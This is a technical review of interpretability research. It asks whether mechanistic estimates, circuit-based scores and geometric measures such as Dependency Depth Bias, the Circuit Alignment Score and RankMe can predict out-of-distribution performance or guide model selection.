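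On networks with 2 hidden layers, the best versions of the method had an error about 1,000 times smaller than sampling for the same number of operations. With 4 hidden layers, their error was 10 to 100 times smaller. With 8, the version with the most terms did worse than sampling. The method also estimated the probabilities of rare events, near 1 in 570,000, with a relative error below 30%, using about as much computation as 5,695 samples. Sampling with the same amount of computation would usually find no such event. These comparisons count arithmetic operations, but other parts of the current code take up most of its running time.

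Wu and colleagues also proved that, for a fixed depth and certain activation functions, their method beats sampling once the layers are wide enough. The theorem concerns the average error over networks with random weights and does not limit the error for any particular network, so the method's output is still an estimate. Anyone relying on it for a given model would have to check it against the model's actual results, as with circuit measures that predict performance without a proof.

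### The distance to a frontier model

ARC describes its result for random networks as part of the "base case" in *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, and expects trained networks to be much harder. Training creates structure that breaks the usual independence assumptions, and the method would need a description of that structure. ARC lists some progress on trained two-layer networks, but in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, one of its researchers writes that ARC does not yet fully understand any non-trivial problem that requires finding and using such structure.

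The guaranteed bounds are also a long way from covering frontier models. Even GPT-2 small has about 14,000 times as many weights as the model that finds the largest number, and it has MLPs and layer normalisation, which the smaller model lacks. Its vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens, so a proof that checked every combination of three tokens would have more than 100 trillion cases. The shorter proofs avoid checking every combination, but researchers worked them out by hand for a mechanism they understood almost completely, and nobody understands a frontier model that well.

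Both approaches also need an exact statement of what to calculate. For the task of finding the largest of four numbers, the correct answer and the set of possible inputs are both well defined. To certify a chatbot, a developer would first need a formal rule for grading its answers and a mathematical description of the prompts it will receive. ARC's researcher proposes learning the mix of prompts from real data and using mechanistic analysis only for the model, but reports that ARC has spent very little time on the problem.

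## Can internal structure predict performance on unseen data?

Guaranteeing a network's performance requires almost complete knowledge of the network, but predicting it may require only a reliable indicator. Developers often have to choose a model before they have labelled examples from the setting where it will be used. For example, a hospital may buy a tumour-detection model that its developer trained on tissue slides from other hospitals. High accuracy on slides like those used in training (in-distribution accuracy) may not carry over to slides that differ systematically from them (out-of-distribution, or OOD, slides). If something measured inside the models on in-distribution slides indicated which model would perform best on the hospital's slides, the hospital could choose without labelling its own slides first.

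### Brackets that fit two rules

*Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (Li, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) tested this idea on 270 small transformers that label strings of brackets as true or false. Two rules fitted all the training data. The counting rule labels a string true if it has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets. The nesting rule also requires each closing bracket to come after the opening bracket it pairs with. The true training examples, such as `(())`, satisfied both rules, and the false ones, such as `()))`, satisfied neither.

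The OOD test consisted of 1,000 strings on which the rules disagree, such as `())(`, which has two brackets of each kind but does not nest. Li and colleagues took the nesting rule as the standard, so a model that labels all these strings false scores 100% and one that only counts scores 0%. The score shows which rule a model follows. It measures quality only if the user wanted the nesting rule, and the training data did not establish that.

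Li and colleagues trained models with one, two or three layers, two or four attention heads per layer, and one of three strengths of weight decay, which keeps weights small during training. They trained each of the 18 combinations 15 times, with different starting weights and data orders. All 270 models reached at least 99% accuracy in-distribution. On the OOD strings, 66 scored 0% and 28 scored at least 90%. Another 18 scored about 55% because they based their answers only on the first bracket. They cannot have relied on this shortcut in-distribution, because it fails on half of the false examples there. Models that differed only in their starting weights or data order could differ by more than 90 percentage points in OOD accuracy.

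Li and colleagues examined each model's attention on in-distribution strings to predict which rule it would follow. A string violates the nesting rule at every position where the closing brackets so far outnumber the opening ones. In `())(`, this happens only at the third position, after one opening and two closing brackets. Each model gives its answer at an end marker after the last bracket. An attention head counts as hierarchical if its attention from that marker separates violations from other positions in at least 80% of the strings that contain both.

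A model with a hierarchical head appears to keep track of nesting, so it should follow the nesting rule on new strings. Among the 180 models with two or three layers, 96% of those with a hierarchical head scored above 50% on the OOD strings. Only 68% of the models that scored above 50% had such a head, so its absence was weaker evidence of a low score. None of the one-layer models had a hierarchical head or learned the nesting rule.

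The next table compares predictors on models that were not used to fit them. AUROC is the probability that a predictor ranks a randomly chosen nesting model above a randomly chosen model of another kind, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

| Predictor | AUROC, random held-out models | AUROC, unseen combination of depth and weight decay |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical head present | 0.85 | 0.73 |
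| Five statistics of attention | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Depth, width and weight decay | 0.95 | 0.54 |

When the behaviour of other models with the same settings was already known, a new model's settings predicted its behaviour better than its attention patterns did. The attention patterns became useful when the settings were new. Developers more often face new settings, since they rarely have dozens of similar models whose out-of-distribution behaviour they already know.

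A second experiment used 79 larger transformers trained to turn English statements into questions. The correct rule moves the main clause's auxiliary verb, so "My dog who doesn't sing does dance" becomes "Does my dog who doesn't sing dance?" A model that always moves the first auxiliary starts with "Doesn't" instead. Both rules gave the right answer on every training sentence. Li and colleagues looked for heads that attend to the main clause's auxiliary. Of the 59 models with such a head, 76% scored above 50% on sentences where the two rules give different answers. The gain is modest, since the published figures imply that about 67% of all 79 models scored above 50%.

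### Heads that predict a rule and work against it

Li and colleagues then tested whether the hierarchical heads in the bracket models help apply the nesting rule. They made every head attend equally to all earlier positions, which removes the attention patterns but leaves the rest of the network in place. The effect depended on which type of hierarchical head a model had.

Violation-detecting heads always attend more to violations. Models with these heads became less accurate on OOD strings after the ablation, as expected if they use the heads to find nesting errors. Sign-matching heads attend to violations if the string ends on one, and to the other positions if it does not. All the OOD strings have equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, so they do not end on a violation, and the heads attend to the other positions. Models with sign-matching heads became more accurate after the ablation,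 which means that the attention pattern had been suppressing the nesting rule. Replacing the attention with its average pattern, or ablating one head at a time, gave the same results. Yet the two types of head were about equally good signs that a model follows the rule.

If learning a rule tends to produce a certain attention head as a side effect, the head's presence can predict that a model has learned the rule even though the head works against it. Li and colleagues suggest this explanation, but also consider that the heads may be useful on familiar strings and malfunction on new ones.

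The suppression result applies to heads classified by their behaviour on OOD strings, whereas the predictions in the table used heads classified on in-distribution strings. A quarter of the heads that match signs in-distribution switch to favouring violations on the OOD strings. When Li and colleagues classified heads by their in-distribution behaviour, ablating either type tended to lower OOD accuracy. The evidence that predictive heads suppress the rule is therefore strongest for heads that researchers can identify only once they have the OOD strings.

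The same ablation lowered in-distribution accuracy by only 0.6% on average, and this effect correlated only weakly (0.24) with the effect on the OOD strings. A researcher who ablated the heads only on in-distribution data could conclude that they hardly matter. In the question task, ablating the predictive heads changed OOD accuracy by less than one percentage point on average, perhaps because other components compensated. Those heads were still useful for predicting OOD performance.

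### Do causal features predict better?

Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) reached an apparently opposite conclusion in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*. They predicted whether a language model's individual answers were correct, and found that features with a causal role in producing the answers were the most robust predictors. One of their methods tests whether the model has computed the intermediate variables the task requires, and another predicts from the values of those variables whether the answer is right. In the price-range task that Alpaca seemed to solve with two boundary checks, a predictor of this kind would use the results of the checks and ignore other patterns that happen to accompany right answers.

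Huang and colleagues predict which of a model's answers are right, while Li and colleagues compare models and predict which rule each one follows. For individual answers, a causal feature has an advantage because, if the model computes its answer from the feature, the connection should last as long as the model uses the same mechanism. An incidental pattern may stop accompanying right answers as soon as the inputs change. Across models, the connection can come from training instead, so a side effect of learning a rule may remain a good sign of that rule among models trained in similar ways.

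The studies also differ in their models and tests. Huang and colleagues used general-purpose language models and tested their predictors on new kinds of input, while Li and colleagues used small models trained for one task and tested theirs on other models. The results don't refute each other, but they are in some tension because causal role made no clear difference to predictive value in the bracket models. Li and colleagues show that a feature can predict a behaviour without supporting it. Testing Huang and colleagues' claim in the bracket models would require checking whether the heads that support the rule remain reliable predictors under larger changes in training than the heads that suppress it.

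*Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers* looks for system-level measurements of a network that indicate future failures, rather than tracing circuits. It defends this approach by analogy with medical biomarkers, which doctors can use without knowing exactly how they relate to the disease. Doctors still need evidence that a biomarker works in patients like theirs. Similarly, a marker tested on one population of models may not work for models trained differently.

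### Circuits as a sign

Other researchers use the circuit itself to predict generalisation. Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, defines circuit stability as the consistency with which a model applies the same circuit across different inputs. A model that adds two-digit numbers with one set of components and three-digit numbers with another has an unstable circuit across these inputs. This could be a sign that it has learned separate procedures and will fail on four-digit numbers. Sun presents three case studies in which stability, or the lack of it, helped to predict aspects of generalisation.

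However, a model can be consistent and still be wrong. A bracket model that always counts may apply one procedure to every string, but it gets every out-of-distribution string wrong when judged by the nesting rule.

In *Inside-Out*, Peng, Ma and colleagues (2026) propose two circuit-based scores for vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches. Dependency Depth Bias is for choosing among models before deployment, and Circuit Shift Score is for monitoring a single model afterwards. Both need images from the new domain but no labels.

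### Dependency Depth Bias

Dependency Depth Bias summarises one model's circuit as a single number and, as its name indicates, concerns how deep in the network the circuit's dependencies lie. Peng and colleagues tested versions labelled global, deep and out. They trained vision transformers from random weights and from five kinds of pretraining. Much of the testing used PACS, a dataset of seven kinds of object in four styles (photos, art paintings, cartoons and sketches). They trained models on one style and tested them on each of the others, which gives 12 tasks. They also used tissue slides from different hospitals and wildlife photographs from different locations.

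The published abstract of *Inside-Out* reports that Dependency Depth Bias improved the correlation with out-of-distribution performance by an average of 13.4% over existing measures, and Circuit Shift Score by 34.1%. The abstract on the conference website gives 11.0% and 45.3%. Existing measures for choosing a model include ATC, which estimates accuracy as the share of predictions whose confidence exceeds a threshold set on familiar data. Others use the model's average confidence or the geometry of its activations.

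The advantage is much smaller over ordinary in-distribution accuracy. The supplement to *Inside-Out* gives separate results for the 12 PACS tasks, which average as follows:

| Measure | Average rank correlation with OOD accuracy | Average r² |
|---|---|---|
| In-distribution accuracy | 0.88 | 0.77 |
| ATC | 0.72 | 0.56 |
| Dependency Depth Bias, global | 0.88 | 0.68 |
| Dependency Depth Bias, deep | 0.88 | 0.87 |
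| Dependency Depth Bias, out | 0.90 | 0.86 |

Measuring in-distribution accuracy requires labels, but only for the kind of data the model was trained on. It ranked models on PACS almost as well as the best circuit score did. However, the deep and out versions of the circuit score had a stronger linear relationship with OOD accuracy than in-distribution accuracy did, which would help in estimating a model's OOD accuracy.

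The models' wide range of accuracy also makes a high correlation easier to achieve. On PACS, models from two of the starting points had average OOD accuracies of 20% and 24%, while those from the other four averaged between 66% and 70%. If each starting point supplied the same number of models and these two groups did not overlap in accuracy, a measure that separated the groups but ordered the models within each one at random would have a rank correlation of about 0.67. A developer needs to choose among the good models, and a measure's correlation over the whole pool may be weak evidence of how well it ranks them.

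### Circuit Shift Score

Circuit Shift Score compares a model's circuit on familiar images with its circuit on new ones. The two circuits belong to the same network, so they have the same possible connections but give them different weights. *Inside-Out* defines several distances between them. The simplest, the Jaccard distance, uses only the strongest connections in each circuit:

distance = 1 - (number of connections in both circuits) / (number of connections in at least one)

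If two circuits each keep 100 connections and share 60, then 140 connections appear in at least one circuit, and the distance is 1 - 60/140 = 0.57. Other versions compare the full lists of weights, for example by rank correlation.

A larger distance should indicate lower accuracy, but an operator who uses the score as an alarm needs to know how large a distance is acceptable. Peng and colleagues set this threshold using images artificially altered with effects such as fog, blur and cartoon-like colouring. Some of the same effects, including snow and frost, appear in the test domains for ImageNet, so the alarm may look more reliable there than it would on an unfamiliar kind of change.

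The tests used one model per dataset, evaluated on 9 to 34 new domains. The nine PACS domains were made by randomly splitting each of three styles into thirds, so they represent only three different shifts. The score compares a model with itself, so it cannot show which of two models is better. A circuit can also change without reducing accuracy. For example, a wildlife model might correctly identify animals by colour during the day and by shape at night.

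Both of these scores depend on how researchers find the circuit. *Inside-Out* compares existing discovery methods by their average deviation from perfect faithfulness. On ImageNet, the deviation ranged from 0.10 to 0.59, compared with 0.73 for randomly chosen connections. An unfaithful circuit might still yield a useful score, but it would be hard to explain why the score works or when it will fail.

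### The Circuit Alignment Score

In *Can Circuit Alignment Predict OOD Generalization?*, Banerjee, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2026) try to rank models without using any images from the new domain. They reason that a robust model should recognise dogs in much the same way in photos and cartoons, but recognise dogs and horses in different ways. Their Circuit Alignment Score (CAS) therefore compares separate circuits for each class in each domain.

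To extract the circuits, Banerjee and colleagues insert small MLPs called adapters into a pretrained network. They train the adapters and a final classification layer, and leave the network's other weights fixed. To find the circuit for dogs in photos, they run the model on photos of dogs, set one adapter neuron at a time to zero, and record how much the output for "dog" changes. They keep the neurons with the largest effects in each layer. They then set each of these neurons to zero again and measure how the kept neurons in the next layer respond, which gives the circuit's connections. For vision transformers, the circuits also include attention heads.

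A graph kernel, a function that compares two graphs, then rates the similarity of two circuits from 0 to 1. The default kernel counts small tree-shaped patterns that both circuits contain. If S_ij is the similarity between the circuit for class i in one domain and the circuit for class j in another, then

CAS = (average of S_ii over all classes) - (average of S_ij over all pairs with i ≠ j)

Here is an invented example with two classes:

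| | Dogs in cartoons | Horses in cartoons |
|---|---|---|
| Dogs in photos | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Horses in photos | 0.3 | 0.7 |

CAS = (0.8 + 0.7)/2 - (0.2 + 0.3)/2 = 0.75 - 0.25 = 0.5

CAS falls if a class's circuit changes between domains, or if the circuits for different classes become more alike. If the two rows were swapped, so that the circuit for dogs in photos resembled the one for horses in cartoons, the average of all four numbers would still be 0.5, but CAS would fall to -0.5 because it subtracts the second average.

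### Which data the score needs

Extracting the circuits for CAS requires images and their class labels, although the abstract describes CAS as a prediction from a model's weights alone. On PACS, Banerjee and colleagues trained each model on three styles and measured its OOD accuracy on the fourth. They computed CAS for every pair of training styles and averaged the results. To predict accuracy on sketches, for example, they compared photos with paintings, photos with cartoons, and paintings with cartoons. Computing the score therefore requires no target data, as claimed, but it does require labelled images from at least two other domains.

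Their choice of settings is harder to reconcile with that claim. They kept 30 neurons per layer on PACS, which has 7 classes, and more on two larger-class image datasets, with 60 on Office-Home (65 classes) and 164 on DomainNet (345 classes). Of the numbers they tried on each dataset, these gave the highest correlation with true OOD accuracy, which a user without target labels could not calculate. On DomainNet, keeping 40 neurons would have lowered the correlation from 0.79 to 0.70. Banerjee and colleagues attribute the larger numbers of neurons to the larger numbers of classes. That might lead to a rule for choosing the setting without target labels, but someone would have to test it on new datasets.

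### Forty-eight models

The main experiment used 48 models, which combined four architectures, four training methods and three forms of regularisation. One training method, standard minimisation of training error, makes no special use of the domains, while the other three encourage the model to treat the training domains alike. The table gives the rank correlation with OOD accuracy on PACS, averaged over the four target styles.

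| Measure | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| CAS | 0.88 |
| Accuracy on held-out images from the training domains | 0.73 |
| CKA | 0.58 |
| SVCCA | 0.23 |
| RSA | 0.14 |

CKA, SVCCA and RSA are common measures of similarity between sets of activations. The comparison of CAS with these measures is hard to interpret because the paper describes their calculation inconsistently. According to the main text, Banerjee and colleagues applied them to numerical summaries of the circuits, but according to the appendix, they applied them to activations near the end of the network, which is the usual method. The comparison with accuracy on the training domains avoids this problem, and CAS also correlated more strongly there, on both Office-Home (0.82 against 0.68) and DomainNet (0.79 against 0.62).

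Random variation in the extraction does not explain these results, because circuits from different samples of the same PACS style had an average dissimilarity of 0.10, compared with 0.50 for different styles. In another experiment, Banerjee and colleagues used an image generator to gradually turn paintings into photos, and CAS fell steadily as the images moved away from the original style.

A larger concern is that the models cluster by training method. Models with standard training tend to have low CAS and OOD accuracy, while those trained with invariant risk minimisation, which encourages consistency across domains, tend to have high values of both. CAS may therefore partly reflect the training method, which a developer already knows. The correlation between CAS and OOD accuracy was still 0.89 to 0.96 within a single training method, but those comparisons mix architectures. None of the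 paper's baselines predicts accuracy from the architecture and training method alone. In the bracket experiment, a similar baseline predicted better than the attention patterns did for models with familiar settings.

### What the ranking guarantee assumes

Banerjee and colleagues call CAS "provably consistent", meaning that its ranking of models approaches the true ranking by OOD accuracy as the number of sampled domains grows. Suppose that one model's CAS exceeds another's by m on average over all domains, and that the difference varies between domains with variance s². If M domains are drawn at random, Chebyshev's inequality gives

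probability of ranking the two models wrongly by CAS ≤ s² / (M m²)

If m and s are both 0.1, the limit is 1/3 for 3 domains and 1/100 for 100. The guarantee is weak for models with similar values on PACS, which has only three training domains. The developer trained the model on those domains, so they are also not a random sample of the domains it may be used on later.

The inequality concerns only the ranking by average CAS. To connect that ranking with accuracy, Banerjee and colleagues assume that a model with higher average OOD accuracy always has a higher average CAS. They acknowledge that they support this assumption with experiments rather than a proof. A correlation of 0.88 suggests that it holds approximately for these 48 models. If it held exactly and there were no sampling error, the correlation would be 1. The theorem therefore adds nothing to the experimental evidence that CAS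 tracks accuracy.

The assumption could easily fail for other models. Suppose a model recognises objects by their typical colours, which works in photos, paintings and cartoons. It could use the same circuit for a given class in all three styles, and different circuits for different classes. Its CAS would be high, but it would do badly on black-and-white sketches. Conversely, a model could recognise dogs in photos with one set of neurons and dogs in cartoons with another, and have a low CAS despite being right about both.

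Banerjee and colleagues do offer a proof for models with perfect accuracy in every domain, arguing that such models must have similar circuits across domains. The proof assumes that any two domains can contain the same image, which is implausible for photos and sketches. It also assumes that the graph kernel treats different routes to the same result as equivalent. But they object to activation measures mainly because these cannot distinguish such routes, and they chose a graph kernel because it can, so this assumption contradicts their reason for using the kernel.

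### Correlations from a few architectures

The Compositional Modularity Index, another structural measure proposed in 2026, has a reported correlation of 0.94, but this figure is imprecise because it is based on only a few architectures. With five architectures, for example, the usual 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.34 to almost 1. Training more copies of the same architectures would help less than adding the same number of new architectures, because copies tend to resemble one another.

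A stronger test would apply the measure to architectures and training methods that were not used to develop it. Li and colleagues came close by holding out whole combinations of depth and weight decay. The predictor that had done best on familiar combinations scored 0.54 on the held-out ones, down from 0.95.

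## Is a measure that correlates with quality good enough to choose a model?

Papers that propose an internal measure of generalisation, such as the Circuit Alignment Score or Dependency Depth Bias, usually report how strongly it correlates with accuracy across a set of models. But a developer who will deploy only one of those models needs the measure to rank a good model first.

A loss is an average error, so lower is better. The generalisation gap is a model's loss on the data it meets in use minus its loss on its training data. Therefore

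deployment loss = training loss + generalisation gap

Suppose a developer has two models:

| | Training loss | Generalisation gap | Deployment loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Model B | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.35 |

A measure that predicted the gap perfectly would rank B above A, although A is the better model. If the measure gave the size of the gap, the developer could add it to the training loss and choose correctly. But most measures only indicate which models have larger gaps. Adding a model's rank on the gap to its rank on training loss doesn't help, because A is first on training loss and second on the gap, B has the reverse, and both total 3.

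### A test on biological data

Developers normally choose a model by validation. They hold back some labelled data of the same kind as the training data and pick the model with the lowest loss on it. *A Generalisation Signal Need Not Be a Model-Selection Signal* (Nagarsekar, Bhat and colleagues, 2026) tests whether internal measures can help when validation becomes unreliable.

Validation can still be a good guide when new data is much harder than the validation data, provided that the models stay in roughly the same order. Nagarsekar and colleagues tried to make validation fail on a drug-response task by moving the examples that were difficult for every model into the deployment set. The rank correlation between validation and deployment losses instead rose from 0.19 to 0.83 and 0.71 in two repetitions, because the difficult examples raised all the models' losses about equally.

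The main experiment trained 48 small feed-forward networks with different widths, depths, learning rates and regularisation settings, and repeated this 20 or 30 times for each task. The tasks were to predict two properties of drug-like molecules, the fitness of protein variants (in the Amylase and Hydrophobic Core datasets), and the response of cancer cells to new drugs.

One internal measure is curvature, or how sharply the training loss rises when the weights move away from their trained values. With a single weight, the loss near its minimum is roughly the minimum plus ½hw², where w is the distance moved and h is the curvature. Moving the weight by 0.1 raises the loss by 0.01 if h is 2, and by 1 if h is 200. With many weights, the second derivatives form a matrix called the Hessian, and its largest eigenvalue is the curvature in the sharpest direction. Researchers have linked flat minima,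 where curvature is low, to good generalisation since the 1990s. Jiang and colleagues compared many such measures in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* (2019). Nakai and colleagues found in *Generalization measures under controlled covariate shift* (2026) that the predictive value of these measures changes when the data shift.

The other main measure was the average squared activation of the hidden units across the layers, using the highest value among several batches of training examples. It takes little compute, and the motivation for it was a bound on the curvature of the final layer's weights. For a network with one output and m training examples, that curvature lies between R/m and R, where R is the largest batch average of the last hidden layer's total squared activation. With 1,000 examples, R = 1 allows any curvature from 0.001 to 1, and R = 2 allows any from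 0.002 to 2. Because these ranges overlap, the bound can be correct for two models without showing which has the higher curvature.

After Nagarsekar and colleagues controlled for learning rate, width and depth, the activation measure had a correlation of 0.16 to 0.35 with the generalisation gap on the molecular tasks, while the largest eigenvalue had almost no correlation with it. Choosing the model with the lowest activation measure worked about as well on those tasks as choosing by validation, but validation was already a reasonable guide.

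Validation had almost no rank correlation with deployment loss on the two protein tasks (0.01 for Amylase and -0.10 for Hydrophobic Core). The next table shows the median squared error of the model that each rule chose on Hydrophobic Core, excluding networks in which more than half of the hidden units never activated.

| Selection rule | Deployment error |
|---|---|
| Best available model | 20.58 |
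| Fewest parameters | 22.08 |
| Activation measure | 22.81 |
| Validation | 22.92 |
| Random choice | 23.05 |
| Validation and activation measure, ranks added | 23.49 |
| Curvature | 25.33 |

Adding the activation measure to validation led to significantly worse model choices than using validation alone. Every protein in the training and validation data was less fit than every protein in the deployment data, so the models had to extrapolate. The models that extrapolated best were typically four times as wide as the ones selected by validation and were trained with about twice the learning rate. Curvature was misleading because its usual relationship with error had reversed. Among networks of one fixed size, those with sharper minima did better on the new proteins, with a rank correlation of -0.76 between curvature and error.

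Picking the smallest network did better than validation mostly by luck. Both methods selected equally narrow networks, although wider ones extrapolated better. The networks picked for their size had effectively random learning rates and regularisation, which happened to be closer to those of the best model. A measure can therefore beat validation on a task without containing any useful information about generalisation.

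### Collapsed networks

On Amylase, choosing networks by the activation measure lowered the median error by 1.39 compared with choosing them by validation, and the error was lower in all 20 repetitions. But in the typical network chosen this way, 99.8% of hidden units were dead, meaning they output zero on every example checked. In 14 of the 20 repetitions, the chosen network gave exactly the same prediction for every protein in the deployment set.

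Such a network has almost no activation and very low curvature, so it looks ideal by both measures. Its median error was 1.145, the same as for always predicting the training average, while the model chosen by validation had an error of 2.54. But a constant prediction can't identify the best enzymes, even though its error is lower.

When Nagarsekar and colleagues then excluded all networks with more than half their units dead, the activation measure's advantage fell to 0.36 and was no longer statistically significant. Excluding only the networks with constant predictions was not enough, because the networks selected by the measure still had about 96% dead units and nearly constant outputs. They devised this check after seeing the Amylase result, and it did not remove the harm on Hydrophobic Core.

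The experiment used small networks without normalisation layers, which makes dead units more common, so the size of these effects may not carry over to large pretrained models. The activation measure may also contain some useful information. In four tests without validation data, adding its ranking to that of the training loss gave a lower median error than the training loss alone. Nagarsekar and colleagues did not test whether these differences were statistically significant.

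### One correlation for many architectures

Many developers start from a published model and use its activations as input to a new classifier. In *A Comparative Study of Label-free Representation Quality Metrics in Deep Learning*, Arputharaj, Jönsson and Eilertsen (2026) examined measures that might identify the best model for this without labels. They recorded final-layer activations from 260 vision models on six image datasets and compared each measure with the accuracy of a linear classifier fitted to the activations.

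The most reliable measure was intrinsic dimension, an estimate of how many numbers are needed to describe where the activation vectors lie. For each of N vectors, let μ be the distance to its second-nearest neighbour divided by the distance to its nearest. The estimate is

d = N / (sum of ln μ over all vectors)

If ln μ averages 0.1, then d is 10. In a space with many dimensions, the two neighbours tend to be almost equally far away, so ln μ is small and d is large. Models with a lower intrinsic dimension tended to be more accurate on all six datasets, with rank correlations from -0.18 to -0.76. On five of the datasets, the correlation stayed significant after controlling for the number of parameters.

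Another measure, RankMe, estimates how many directions the activations spread over. It equals k if they spread equally over k directions, and approaches 1 if a single direction dominates. The table gives rank correlations with accuracy on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes.

| Measure | All models | ConvNeXt | RegNet | ResNet | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intrinsic dimension | -0.60 | -0.81 | -0.56 | -0.06 | -0.56 |
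| RankMe | 0.24 | 0.82 | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.60 |
| RankMe divided by vector length | -0.14 | 0.27 | -0.54 | -0.42 | 0.11 |

Intrinsic dimension correlates strongly with quality across all the models, but it would be a poor way to choose between ResNets. RankMe, by contrast, ranks models well within each architecture but poorly across all of them. Arputharaj and colleagues advise against using these measures to rank different architectures together.

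Even within an architecture, RankMe may add little to what a developer already knows from a model's size. Longer activation vectors allow a higher RankMe, and larger models often have both longer vectors and better accuracy. Dividing RankMe by the vector length makes its correlations with accuracy weak or negative.

The correlation can also depend on how the models were trained. A measure of how tightly the activations cluster had a correlation of -0.81 with CIFAR-100 accuracy among models trained without labels, but only -0.03 among those trained with labels.

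A measure can also predict how the test behaves instead of how good the model is. The condition number, which compares the most and least stretched directions in the activations, had a correlation of 0.37 with a linear classifier's accuracy on Places-365, a set of scene photographs. The researchers had fitted this classifier by least squares, a method that is sensitive to the condition number. The correlation fell to 0.04 when they replaced the classifier with one that copies the label of the nearest training image.

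### Choosing the layer afterwards

Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, studied checkpoints, or copies of a model saved at intervals during training. Some of their prompts listed sums whose answers were 1, 2, 3 and so on, followed by a question such as 68 - 60. A model that continues the pattern gives the next number in the list, while one that does the subtraction gives 8. The open model OLMo3-32B scored 81% on this test after 2.17 trillion tokens of training, 0% after 2.19 trillion and 81.7% after 2.21 trillion, while its scores on common datasets stayed stable.

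Wen and colleagues used these swings to test seven measures based on activations or gradients, including RankMe. They calculated each measure at every layer of every checkpoint, correlated it with the probability of the right answer, and reported the layer with the strongest correlation. The averages over 14 datasets ranged from 0.35 to 0.56. A random measure scored 0.4 under the same procedure, so these correlations are weaker evidence of a moderate relationship than they would normally be.

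Random numbers can correlate this well with performance because the researchers chose the layer after seeing the correlations. Suppose a measure is pure noise and there are 30 checkpoints. Its correlation with performance at any one layer will average 0, with a standard deviation of 1/√29, or about 0.19. Among 50 independent layers, the highest correlation will typically be about 0.4, a little over two standard deviations above the average. Real layers are not independent, so the exact figure depends on the model.

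The best of the seven measures exceeded chance by about 0.16, and the worst fell below chance. On one dataset, the RankMe of the activations had a correlation with quality of 0.65 at one layer and -0.67 at another. A developer would have to know in advance which layer to use and whether a high value was good or bad. Researchers can avoid the selection effect by choosing the layer and direction on some models or datasets and reporting the correlation on others. The same precaution applies to settings in circuit measures, such as the number of neurons to keep.

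Simple behavioural tests were a better guide in this study, although the evidence comes from only a few checkpoints. Wen and colleagues used prompts like the subtraction question to pick one checkpoint that generalised well and one that generalised badly. After further training on mathematics, the first scored 36.3% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and the second scored 29.8%. The first also did better than the final checkpoint of the original training run.

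### Regret and a handful of labels

The cost of a wrong choice is called selection regret:

regret = quality of the best available model - quality of the chosen model

Regret and rank correlation can give opposite verdicts on a measure. In this invented example, two measures rank the same five models.

| Accuracy | Rank by measure 1 | Rank by measure 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2 | 1 |
| 70% | 1 | 5 |
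| 60% | 3 | 4 |
| 50% | 4 | 3 |
| 40% | 5 | 2 |

Measure 1 has a rank correlation of 0.9 with accuracy, but the model it ranks first is 20 percentage points less accurate than the best model. Measure 2 ranks a model with the highest accuracy first, even though its rank correlation with accuracy is 0.

Lin, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *AgentSSL*, measured regret, the accuracy lost by not choosing the best candidate, on large pools of candidates. They had AI agents write programs that train image classifiers from a few labelled images and many unlabelled ones. These programs and human-designed methods produced 16,977 trained candidates for six datasets. The label-free measures they tested mostly describe how well a model's predictions or activations separate into clusters. On one task with photographs of diseased retinas, choosing among the human-designed methods by their average rank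 on such measures gave a regret of 43 percentage points.

The alternative was active selection, in which someone labels a few test images and picks the program that appears to do best. With 25 labels or fewer, it led to much less regret than the label-free measures. Methods for deciding which images to label did not clearly improve on choosing them at random, which had the lowest average regret on the human-designed candidates.

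As few as 25 labels can be enough because they reveal large differences in accuracy. If one model is 75% accurate and another is 45% accurate, and their errors are independent, the better one has about a 99% chance of scoring higher on 25 random images. For models with accuracies of 75% and 73%, the chance is only slightly above 50%, but choosing the wrong one lowers accuracy by only 2 points. With thousands of candidates, some will do well on the 25 images by luck, so the winner's score on those images is likely to overstate its accuracy.

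Some label-free measures worked well in some cases. On CLEVR, where the task is to count objects in computer-generated scenes, three clustering measures had a regret of 0% and 3% on the two pools of programs that agents developed with feedback from a small validation set. Their regret was 15% and 39% on the pools that agents developed with label-free feedback.

Labels used for selection are unavailable for training. Lin and colleagues compared two methods. One trained on all the labels and chose the program with a label-free measure, and the other trained on half the labels and used the other half for selection. With randomly chosen images, splitting the labels raised accuracy by 26 points on the retinal photographs and by 10 on KITTI, a set of driving scenes. It lowered accuracy by 1 to 6 points on the other four datasets, where the label-free measure already worked reasonably well.

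Validation in the protein experiment used only proteins with low fitness, so a few labels from the deployment setting would also have been an informative baseline there. Because each label would require a laboratory measurement, a reliable label-free measure would be more useful for proteins than for photographs, which anyone can label.

### Tests for a selection measure

Most of the measures in these studies are geometric, not causal. They describe the shape of the loss or the arrangement of a model's activations, and nobody has to intervene on a component to compute them. Their failures are therefore not evidence that circuit measures fail. They do show which tests a circuit measure should pass before a developer relies on it to choose a model:

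- Researchers should report the regret of the chosen model, along with the regret of a random choice. On Hydrophobic Core, validation had a regret of about 2.3, barely better than 2.5 for a random choice.
- The measure should lead to better choices than validation, a simple property such as model size, and about 25 labels from the deployment setting. If the measure itself needs labelled data, the alternatives should have access to the same labels.
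- It should work on new architectures and training methods, with the layer, direction and other settings fixed beforehand. The test data should include natural changes as well as artificial ones. Yu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *ODP-Bench*, evaluated ten methods of predicting performance without labels, using 1,444 models and 29 datasets. Most of the methods did well on images with artificial corruption, such as added noise, but generally failed on natural shifts.
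- Researchers should check the chosen model for collapse by counting its dead units and measuring how much its predictions vary. They can do both on training data. A score that rewards a model for using the same circuit in every setting could favour a network that ignores its input, though the Circuit Alignment Score offers some protection because it also penalises similar circuits for different classes.

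## Is a model that is easier to interpret a better model?

Researchers measure how easy a network is to interpret by counting the neurons that respond to a recognisable concept, asking people to predict what will activate a feature, or looking for the smallest circuit that still reproduces a behaviour. A network's neurons can become much harder to interpret without any change in its answers, so developers choosing a model can't assume that one that does well on these measures is more accurate.

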